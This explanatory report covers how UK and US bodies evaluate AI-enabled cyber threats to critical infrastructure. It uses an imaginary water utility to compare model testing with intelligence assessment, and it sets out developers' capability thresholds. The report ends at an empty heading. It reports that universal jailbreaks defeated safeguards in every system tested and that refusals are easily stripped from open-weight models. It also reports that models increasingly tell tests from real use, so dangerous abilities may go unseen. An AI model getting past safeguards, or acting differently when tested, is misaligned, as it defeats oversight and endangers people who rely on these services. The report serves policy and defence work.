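# How governments evaluate AI-enabled cyber threats to critical infrastructure and national security

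## What a government evaluator needs to find out

AI-enabled cyber threats are attacks on computer systems that AI models carry out or help people carry out. Governments have long judged cyber dangers by studying hostile states and criminals. Since 2023, some governments have also tested the AI models. Their staff give a model a computer, a practice target and a goal, and record how far it gets. The results matter most for power, water, health, finance and defence, where an attack can hurt people who don't use the affected computers.

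Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests the most capable models and advises on their risks. In July 2026 the government announced that responsibility for AISI would pass to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, issues security guidance, helps victims of attacks recover and leads the country's defence against hostile states and cyber criminals. AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. It makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could endanger national security. The US government now calls AI "super intelligence" (Terrill, *What AI’s rebrand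 to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, 2026), and the centre was recently renamed. Its page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has the new name but includes an assessment still labelled CAISI.

AI developers also test their own models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published when AISI began under that earlier name, justifies a public body on the grounds that developers share no common standard of testing and that national security evaluations require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

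### From model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or connect to another machine by itself. To let it act, engineers add software called a harness (many researchers say "scaffold"), which gives the model instructions, memory and tools such as a command line. A model working this way is called an agent. If the goal is to get into a test computer, for example, the model might write a command that lists the programs running there. The harness runs the command and returns the result as new text, which the model uses to write the next command. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or uses up its allowance of text.

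The harness makes a large difference to the score. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, researchers spent two weeks improving the harness around one leading model, which raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The best harness reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text allowance that an unimproved one used. A test result therefore describes a model in a particular harness with a particular budget. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to the US Congress by the head of the industry-funded Frontier Model Forum, adds two more layers, the computing environment where the agent runs and the outside tools it can use.

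Developers add safeguards before releasing a model. They train it to refuse harmful requests, run filters that read conversations and block dangerous output, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. These safeguards mostly slow misuse rather than stop it. AISI found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested, though the effort required varied greatly. For two models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the later model's. AISI often found safeguards outside biology much easier to defeat.

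Safeguards offer the least protection on an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the files for anyone to run. A user can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off the filters, and the developer cannot repair that copy afterwards. When evaluators test a model with its safeguards on, they measure its capabilities and its safeguards together, and they learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards.

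### A water utility and its two networks

Critical infrastructure means the services a society cannot go without for long, such as electricity, water, hospitals, payments and communications, and the equipment that delivers them. The example here is an imaginary regional water utility that supplies a few hundred thousand people and has two employees looking after its computers.

The water utility's office network holds email, customer accounts, billing and engineering drawings. A second network connects the industrial control system, which includes the computers and controllers that start pumps, open valves and measure out chlorine, and the screens operators use to monitor them. The two networks should be separate and mostly are, but a server copies pressure and flow readings to the office network for monthly reports, and an outside contractor logs in remotely to service the pumps.

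An intruder in a water company's office network can steal customers' bank details or lock up the billing system without interrupting the water supply, but an intruder in the control system may be able to stop the water or spoil it. The methods of attack also differ. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, with separate versions for different sorts of system. According to a comparison by the security company Palo Alto Networks, only the version for industrial control systems includes steps for disabling the functions that would let operators or safety equipment respond, and for interfering with the physical process. That version does not include copying data out of the network, which is a standard step in an office attack. A model that does well against office computers may therefore still know too little about pumps and controllers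 to do anything deliberate with them.

### How an attack unfolds

*Common cyber attacks* (NCSC, 2016) sorts the weaknesses that attackers use into flaws, which are mistakes in the design or writing of software; features, which work as intended but can be misused; and user errors, such as choosing an easily guessed password. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to gain access or control. Finding a flaw and building an exploit are separate tasks, and many flaws never lead to a usable exploit.

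A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists yet. According to the NCSC, zero-days sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds in 2016, and more capable and better-funded attackers tended to use them. AI is making zero-days less scarce. Meserole says Google's Big Sleep agent had found about twenty in widely used open-source software by the summer of 2025, and describes 2026 agents as able to find serious flaws at scale.

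Most attackers don't need anything as rare as a zero-day. Once a flaw becomes public, somebody builds a reusable tool to exploit it, sometimes within days, and anyone can then use it. If the water utility installs fixes only once a year, a flaw that the maker fixed ten months ago is as useful to an intruder as a zero-day.

The NCSC describes an attack in four stages: survey, delivery, breach and "affect". The last stage covers everything an intruder does once inside, which is too broad for an evaluator trying to see where a model succeeds and where it gets stuck. A five-part sequence, closer to the finer divisions in MITRE's catalogue, is more useful. At the water utility, it might go as follows.

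The attacker starts with reconnaissance, gathering whatever is public, such as staff names, the contractor's login page, and a procurement notice that gives the make of the pump controllers. The attacker then gains a foothold on a single office machine by deceiving an employee or exploiting a flaw in the remote-login server.

An intruder on that machine has only the rights of the billing clerk who uses it. MITRE explains that intruders can often explore a network with such rights but need higher permissions to achieve their goals. Gaining privileges means finding a misconfigured system or another flaw that gives the attacker those permissions, ideally through an administrator's account. The attacker then moves through the network to find the real target. CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, describes this as passing through several systems and accounts, sometimes with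 legitimate passwords and the network's own tools, which makes the intruder look much like an employee at work. In this example, the attacker moves from the billing machine to the server that copies the readings, and from there to the control system.

The final stage is the effect. A criminal might encrypt the utility's files and demand payment. A foreign intelligence service might do nothing visible and keep its access for a crisis.

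Each stage depends on the one before, so an agent that can complete each stage separately may still fail to complete the full sequence. If an agent succeeded at each of the five stages 80% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would complete the full sequence about 33% of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). An agent that could retry after a failure would do better, unless the failure had alerted someone.

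### Capability, threat and risk

Much confusion about AI and hacking comes from using "capability," "threat" and "risk" interchangeably. Capability is what a model can do under stated conditions. A threat is someone who would harm a particular target. Risk is how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

NCSC defines risk as the potential for a threat to exploit a vulnerability with some harmful result. It says the harm depends on the attacker's capability and motivation, and on the opportunities the victim offers. AI evaluators use "capability" to mean what a model can do, whereas in this older usage it means what an attacker can do. To gain the model's capability, an attacker has to obtain the model, get past its safeguards, and build or borrow a harness that works.

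A model that gets from an office computer to the pumps of a simulated waterworks in a test has demonstrated a capability. A gang that has already extorted money from other utilities and can get hold of the model is a threat. The risk to a particular water utility also depends on facts that testing the model can't reveal, such as whether anyone watches the network at night, whether the contractor's login requires more than a password, and whether staff can run the pumps by hand and for how many days.

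A new model can raise attackers' capability overnight without much changing this utility's risk, if the control system can't be reached from outside. But if the utility's remote-login server has a default password, it is in serious danger even from attackers who have no AI.

However, capability can change the threat by making more targets worth attacking. Meserole argues that small, under-resourced operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government may not have been worth a skilled attacker's time, and that this will probably change as AI automates more of the work. This forecast comes from a body that AI developers fund and includes no measurements, but it is plausible because an attack that costs less can be profitable with a smaller ransom. If evaluators raised their estimate of attackers' skill but kept last year's list of likely victims, they would overlook these small operators.

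### Four questions

A government evaluator needs to find out what the model can do on its own, what it adds for each kind of attacker, which real targets would be compromised, and how soon the capability will be widely available.

"Alone" means with no person directing the agent between the start and the result. This matters because skilled labour has always limited the number of attacks, and an agent that needs no supervision removes much of that limit. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported on 1 December that two of the best current models had solved the hardest simulated network AISI has built. Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because a model may fail for lack of skill or because the harness was poor or the budget small. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, add that models now more often distinguish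 tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

A model's uplift is how much it adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools. There is plenty of evidence that attackers use AI. Meserole cites groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea that have used agents for reconnaissance, exploitation, moving through networks and stealing data, as well as fairly unskilled criminals who sell AI-generated ransomware. This doesn't establish uplift, because some of these attackers would have succeeded without AI. Measuring uplift takes a comparison, such as the one AISI made in biology, where non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol compared with non-experts who had only the internet. For the water utility, uplift would vary by attacker. A state hacking team may mainly gain speed and the ability to pursue more targets at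 once, while a political activist may become able to carry out an attack that was previously out of reach. A resentful employee already has initial access but might need a good deal of help with the controllers.

Real targets are usually harder to attack than test networks. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on one simulated company network in 2026, AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's reservations that the test network had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and that the model was not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. A utility with two IT staff may be closer to the test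 network than to a well-defended system. An evaluator has to learn from the water industry and its regulators how many utilities are in that position.

The last question is how long defenders have to prepare before attackers can make practical use of a new ability, an interval AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". Abilities that appear first in a few expensive, guarded models later turn up in cheap ones and in open-weight ones. AISI cited outside estimates that open models trailed the leading closed ones by four to eight months. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can shorten the buffer, and Meserole warns that the copy acquires the abilities without the safeguards. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), published in November, warned that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The water utility could put a stronger login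 on its contractor's connection within a week, but replacing the controllers at its pumping stations would take years.

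## How testing a model differs from conventional threat assessment

The NCSC's warning that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years came from analysts who study hostile states and criminals. Testing a model could not have produced this warning, because tests don't involve an attacker choosing a victim or deciding when to strike. Governments relied on judgements like this long before anyone measured a language model's hacking skill. Officials now have both kinds of evidence, and for several months in 2026 the two seemed to conflict.

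### How analysts reach a judgement

A threat assessment is an analyst's judgement, drawn from intelligence and other sources, of what hostile actors can do and are likely to do. In Britain, NCSC Assessment writes the assessments of cyber threats. According to NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), the team combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. To assess the threat to the imaginary water utility, an analyst might use an intercepted conversation between members of a ransomware gang (criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment), the records of a break-in at another utility, and a security company's study of the gang's software.

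The analyst uses this material to judge the attacker's intent, capability and opportunity. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which explains the scoring behind the 2023 National Risk Register, describes how departments weigh attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of likely targets, then combine the three into a percentage chance that a severe but plausible attack happens at least once in the next two years. Intent can change that estimate a great deal, since a hostile state that could stop the utility's pumps might prefer to save its access for a crisis.

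The UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets standards for analysts across government. Under the *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), analysts should separate what they know from what they assume, weigh rival explanations, consider whether an adversary is deceiving them, and say how a new judgement differs from the last one. A judgement should also be possible to disprove, so it needs a claim, a probability word and a time limit. "Criminals are taking a growing interest in AI" has no probability or date, and it's hard to think of an event that would contradict it.

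Analysts keep a fully referenced copy of each assessment for audit, but the public sees less. Tech Monitor reported that when the NCSC released its May 2025 assessment of AI, the minister Pat McFadden said the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment. The published version gave the conclusions without the secret evidence.

### The probability yardstick

UK analysts choose their probability words from a fixed list, which the government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out with approximate ranges.

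| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | about 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use words because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. The range attached to each term still commits them to a rough probability. Without the ranges, one minister could read "likely" as slightly better than even and another as nearly certain. Some terms indicate a higher probability than they seem to. A "realistic possibility" is close to an even chance, and events that analysts call "unlikely" should still happen about three times in ten.

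Analysts separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low to show how sound the basis for a judgement is, given the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. An analyst could call an attack highly likely with low confidence, meaning that the evidence supports that judgement but a few new reports might overturn it. NCSC's published AI assessments of 2024 and 2025 contain probability words but no confidence ratings, so a reader can't tell how easily a new model would have changed the analysts' minds.

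### What NCSC has forecast about AI

NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, mostly by improving methods that attackers already used. It broke the gains down by type of attacker and stage of attack. Novices would gain most, in phishing (deceptive messages that steal passwords or deliver hostile software) and similar tricks. Skilled groups would gain little in moving through a network after the first break-in, and novices would gain nothing there. The paper made no separate judgement about critical infrastructure. It assumed no significant breakthrough in AI, and warned that one could change the outlook for malware and zero-days.

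NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, focused more on infrastructure. NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws in unpatched systems. This was highly likely to increase the threat to critical infrastructure and its suppliers, particularly where industrial control equipment had weak security. If defences failed to keep pace, there was a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. NCSC thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely in that period because skilled people would still need to be involved.

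In November 2026, NCSC rated it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations, according to Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026). NCSC named China as the state best placed to use AI against infrastructure and said China highly likely intends to do so. China, Russia and Iran have repeatedly denied similar accusations, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026).

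NCSC's language had become firmer over the year. In June, its chief executive, Richard Horne, had said that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in ageing technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The ransomware forecast is also easier to check than the 2025 infrastructure judgements, because ransomware attacks are observable events, while those judgements concerned "threat" and "vulnerability", which nobody can observe directly.

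### What attackers did with AI in 2026

Evidence from the first eight months of 2026 showed attackers using AI more, but mainly for familiar work. In February, CrowdStrike, a company that sells cyber defences, said that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year (Palmer, *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, 2026). *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) describes a study of 832 accounts that the AI developer Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. These accounts are direct evidence of use, but they include only the customers that one company caught. Research released around the Black Hat security conference in August suggested that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks without changing their methods (THE Journal, *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks*, 2026).

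*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tally, lists 80 reported attacks with known or credibly suspected AI use in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI ran the attack alone or semi-autonomously in 79 of the 2026 cases (45%), compared with 13 of the 2025 cases (16%) and none of the 27 from 2024. These figures don't measure how fast real attacks grew, because the tally counts published reports, which become more common when journalists and security companies take an interest in a subject. Only 57 of the 289 attacks since 2023 were reported by at least two independent publishers.

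AI models were finding flaws much faster than attackers seemed to be using them. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes GCHQ, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers then issued fixes at record rates, but that by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin also reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argued that AI-enabled attacks would still probably grow, because an attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, while a defender's agent can shut down the system it is supposed to protect.

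Horne said that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that Britain faced a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, also reported that as of 3 November experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) describes a change that began in September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers combined harnesses built for authorised security testing with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. One such harness, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks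 caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold.

NCSC said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no capabilities beyond those of a typical attacker. The agents made attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect.

The two November statements are hard to reconcile. Analysts may have needed several weeks of incident reports to recognise a rise that was already under way. Or AI-assisted attacks may have increased without total exploitation rising to match, because attackers were using agents for work they used to do by hand. It is unclear from the published accounts which explanation is correct.

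### How the earlier forecasts have held up

The main judgement of 2024 and 2025, that AI would improve existing attack methods, has held up well. The security news site HSToday reported that NCSC's 2025 annual review reached the same view of attackers' behaviour. According to Constantin, 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began with one of four established methods: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote services. The November reports also support the 2025 forecasts that more attackers would gain AI tools and use them against unpatched systems.

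NCSC also expected skilled attackers to use AI automation by 2027 both to work at greater scale and to avoid detection. So far they have reached greater scale, but the attacks NCSC described are easy to notice. Stealthier attacks may exist, and defenders would be slower to find and report them.

NCSC's 2025 judgement that fully automated "advanced" attacks were unlikely looks the weakest. *AI Hacking Incidents* classes 25 attacks since 2023 as run by AI on its own, and the best models have now solved AISI's hardest simulated network. Whether such attacks count as "advanced" is arguable, since an agent that noisily tries old flaws one after another hardly qualifies. Even if an advanced attack occurs before the forecast period ends, "unlikely" allowed about a three-in-ten chance. The reasoning behind the forecast has held up less well than the forecast itself, because models no longer need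 a skilled person at every step, at least on test networks.

Public evidence is not yet enough to confirm that AI has raised the threat to infrastructure in the way NCSC expected. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that Horne counted 200 attacks on UK critical infrastructure in the first five months of 2026, but that total doesn't separate attacks that used AI from the rest. National totals help even less. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances* reports that NCSC rated 80 incidents as nationally significant in its 2026 review, against 204 in the previous one. But Horne had called the number "fairly steady" in April, so the two reviews may not have counted in the same way.

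### The two methods compared

| | Capability evaluation | Threat assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Object studied | A model in a particular harness, with a fixed token budget (its text allowance) | Hostile states and criminals, and the targets open to them |
| Evidence | Logs of repeated attempts at a set task | Intelligence, incident reports, industry and academic work; often incomplete and sometimes planted |
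| Direction in time | What the model can do now, possibly before its release | What attackers have done, projected forward to a stated date |
| Kind of uncertainty | Luck between attempts, and doubt about whether the task resembles a real attack | Missing or misleading information, and the choices people will make |
| Repeatability | Another team can rerun the test with the same model and network | Another team can review the same file, but nobody can rerun the next two years |
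| What would prove it wrong | A model succeeds where evaluators said it couldn't, or a recorded success turns out to be a shortcut | Events turn out differently across many judgements; a single miss proves little |

Evaluators can reduce some of their uncertainty by running more attempts. If a model succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on that task is about 26% to 88%. With 60 successes in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. An analyst can't narrow a forecast this way and has to wait for new information or for the forecast date to pass. However, running more attempts won't show whether the practice network resembles a real utility's.

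One genuine success in a test is stronger evidence of what a model can do than many failures, whereas whether a single predicted event happens is very weak evidence of how well an analyst judged its probability. To check whether NCSC uses "highly likely" properly, somebody would have to collect all its judgements with that label and see whether 80% to 90% came true.

### One question, answered both ways

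Will attackers use AI-enabled malware in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure by 2028? NCSC's answer is "highly likely", or 80% to 90%.

An analyst might reach that figure by starting with intent. Ransomware is already the most common threat to most firms, and HSToday reports that criminals pick victims in any sector according to how likely they are to pay, how badly downtime would hurt them and how sensitive their data is. A water company or hospital fits that description. Cheap agents now give attackers the capability, and old, unpatched systems give them the opportunity. Since the crime is already common, most of the remaining doubt is whether the criminals' software will involve AI.

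An evaluator would build a simulated utility, tell an agent to reach the file server and lock a set of dummy files, and count the successes. Suppose the agent succeeded in six of ten attempts, each costing £50, and three of the four failures came at the login between the office network and the control system. A gang could learn roughly what it would be buying, and the utility would learn which login to strengthen first. A conventional threat assessment that rates an attack "highly likely" doesn't identify the model, the price or the stage at which a defence worked.

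A 60% success rate on the range does not mean a 60% chance of an attack, because the score leaves out whether anyone will try, how many times and against whom. NCSC's judgement takes all of those into account. If no criminal can get hold of the model, its success rate makes no difference to the forecast. A much lower rate might be enough for a gang with many targets. If the gang had a 10% chance against each of thirty similar utilities, and the attempts were independent, it would have about a 96% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.9^30).

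The judgement is also limited because it gives the chance of at least one attack somewhere in the country, which is a poor guide to the risk for any single operator. If Britain had 1,000 equally exposed operators whose risks were independent, an 85% chance of at least one attack among them would mean a chance of only about 0.19% for each. In reality the risks are linked, because a flaw in one widely used product could expose hundreds of operators at once.

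The wording may also cause disputes later. "AI-powered malware" might mean a program that AI helped to write or one that consults a model while it runs. Locking a water company's billing records could count as much as stopping its pumps. Investigators also often can't prove that AI was involved. *AI Hacking Incidents* grades only 146 of its 289 cases as confirmed.

### What each method misses

Testing can reveal an ability before any attacker uses it. This is its main advantage for infrastructure, where replacing vulnerable equipment takes years. But testing can't reveal an attacker's intent. NCSC could not have concluded from tests on a simulated network that China is highly likely to want to use AI against British infrastructure, or that a particular gang has started targeting hospitals.

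Conventional threat assessment examines real behaviour, but the evidence arrives late. A victim has to notice the intrusion and report it, and then an investigator has to recognise that an AI agent carried it out. The rise that NCSC described on 24 November had started in September, when observers could see no surge. Victims and investigators are more likely to catch noisy attacks than quiet ones, so the record probably overstates how clumsy AI-assisted attackers are. NCSC warned that future harnesses might be built for stealth.

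In September, someone relying only on incident reports could have concluded that the summer's warnings were exaggerated, while someone relying only on test scores might have expected a surge months earlier and the wrong kind of attack. The attacks that came in the autumn used cheap models to try old weaknesses at high speed. Testing the most capable model on the hardest available network would have been a poor guide to them. Testing an inexpensive open model against unpatched systems, using a freely available harness, would probably have been a better one.

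The two kinds of evidence can correct each other. Test results can prompt analysts to revise a forecast before any incident occurs. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (December 2026) said that the progress of frontier models had changed the risk calculation for every organisation. Incident reports show evaluators which harnesses and weaknesses attackers use, and therefore which attacks are worth the expense of testing.

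## Choosing which attacks to test for and where to set thresholds

Evaluators can't test the claim that AI threatens infrastructure until they specify who would attack, what they would attack and what the AI would do for them. They do this through threat modelling, in which they name an attacker, a target and a harmful result, list the stages the attacker has to complete, and identify the stage that currently requires the most skill, time or money. The test then measures whether a model reduces the skill, time or money needed for that stage.

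For the imaginary water utility, evaluators might test whether a cheap open-weight model can get from one office computer to the billing server and its backups for less than a criminal would pay a skilled person. Choosing the wrong stage of the attack would waste the test. If criminals can already write convincing phishing emails for almost nothing, a model that writes slightly better ones changes little.

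The Frontier Model Forum advises AI developers assessing cyber risk to start from the most severe outcomes and look at past disasters such as NotPetya, the destructive malware of 2017. It recommends that they then write down their assumptions about attackers' skills, tools and resources, so that others can challenge them and update them as attackers change their methods.

### How Google DeepMind looks for bottlenecks

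Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, describe Google DeepMind's method for finding the stages of an attack that take the most effort. They argue that a company's security team can't tell what to fix from existing tests, such as a model's high score at working out how a program functions without its source code. They propose measuring the effort an attack requires instead. Finding a zero-day vulnerability can take specialists months, which keeps most attackers from trying, and a model that did most of that work would remove the barrier.

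The first of the method's four steps is to assemble a collection of typical attacks. The researchers compare it to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation, because its contents have to change as attackers' habits do. They drew on incident databases, interviews with experts, and more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. They kept attacks that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI, including phishing, malware, zero-day attacks and floods of traffic that knock a service offline.

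Next, the researchers divided each attack into seven stages, using a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, and looked for bottlenecks, which are stages where attackers face serious difficulty and defenders have a good chance of stopping them. For each stage, they considered how much time, labour and specialist knowledge it takes, and how hard the work is to repeat against many targets. In a zero-day attack, finding the flaw and building a reliable exploit are both bottlenecks, and the attacker must also strike before anyone else discovers and fixes the flaw.

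They then built tests for the bottlenecks. Outside organisations helped write 50 tasks, all new so that the model could not have seen the answers in its training data. The method calls for measuring how quickly and reliably the model completes a stage, how much expertise its user needs, and whether the model can repeat the work on other targets.

The last step combines the results into a "cost differential score", possibly giving more weight to common or serious attacks. But the published results are success rates and a chart of where savings look likely, which do not show how much money or time an attacker would save. Other researchers have not solved this problem either. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 experts and still lists methods for connecting AI capabilities to real-world harm among the field's priorities.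 Employees of Irregular co-wrote the paper, and the company sells AI evaluations, so it could gain from more demand for them.

The bottlenecks also change quickly. The Gemini model that DeepMind tested in 2025 solved 40% of the tasks on avoiding detection and tracing, but only about 6% of those on exploiting flaws. By August 2026, OpenAI's strongest model did best at exploiting flaws. An evaluator still using the 2025 list of bottlenecks would overestimate how hard that stage is for attackers.

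Records of past AI use leave out attacks that nobody attempted because older models weren't good enough. DeepMind's typical attacks also include no separate pattern for industrial control systems, although Stuxnet, which damaged industrial equipment, appears as an example of a zero-day attack. A government evaluator studying infrastructure would have to add patterns for attacks on pumps, turbines and valves.

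### More capable attackers, more attacks and new autonomous risks

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish three ways AI could make cyber attacks worse. "Capability uplift" means people can carry out attacks they previously couldn't. "Throughput uplift" means attackers can do what they already did faster and against more victims. The third is new risks from autonomous systems, such as agents that choose their own route through a network and hide their activity without an operator.

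Capability uplift, throughput and autonomy need different experiments. To measure capability uplift, an evaluator compares people who have the model with people who don't. To measure throughput, the evaluator tracks the cost of each successful attack and how many attacks one person can run at once. To study autonomy, the evaluator runs the agent without human help and watches what it does.

The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in autumn 2026 were a case of throughput uplift, which a test for new abilities alone would have missed.

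### The thresholds developers use

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, that triggers stronger protections when a model reaches it. The Frontier Model Forum compares it with three alternatives:

- A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training. It is easy to measure, but a model that took more computing power to train isn't always more dangerous.
- A risk threshold is a likelihood or severity of harm. It measures what governments most want to know, but nobody can estimate it reliably. (Evaluators can also work backwards from a tolerable level of harm to a capability threshold.)
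- An outcome threshold describes a harmful scenario and how far the model helps bring it about. Realistic scenarios are hard to define and test.

Most developers use capability thresholds as a compromise. The Forum also suggests using computing power to decide which models deserve attention, then comparing each with a reference model to see whether its abilities have changed materially. It lists the following cyber thresholds for five of its members.

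| Developer | What reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help, beyond public tools, that lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Automated takeover of a well-protected company network; automated exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them; or widespread economic damage through fraud |
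| Microsoft | Four levels, from low to critical. "High" includes meaningful help for low-to-medium-skilled people with highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure |

The developers' thresholds often cover AI that enables unskilled people to carry out sophisticated attacks, or that completes an attack with no human help. Only Microsoft's mentions critical infrastructure by name. The Forum acknowledges that the frameworks generally contain little about how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use AI, even though those groups could do the most harm. Hostile states are a government's main concern, so it can't adopt the developers' thresholds unchanged.

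OpenAI, the Forum's sixth example, sets two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). They are meant to prevent "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A hardened system is one set up to resist attack.

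A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if, without human intervention, it can find and develop working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a broad goal. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches the lower High threshold. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

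### How GPT-6 Astra came to be rated Critical

In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and monitored the rest. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026), and two days later it released the model with limits on access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Tightening controls before the threshold was confirmed was sensible,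 because a laboratory that waits for proof has to run a possibly dangerous model under weaker controls in the meantime.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into exploits, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. Stronger evidence came from tests in which experts gave Astra a target and a goal but no advice. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12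 hours.

Irregular also tested Astra, and its results make the classification less clear. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, and its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. OpenAI described the browser and operating system in its own tests as hardened, so by its definition Astra had successfully attacked hardened targets, though a reader with a stricter definition could take Irregular's result as evidence that it hadn't.

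The framework doesn't define how many systems count as "many" or which are "critical". The evidence fits the zero-day route best. It is strong evidence that Astra can attack widely used software, but much weaker evidence that it can attack a water utility's pump controllers, because none of the targets OpenAI named was an industrial control system.

### Thresholds set by governments

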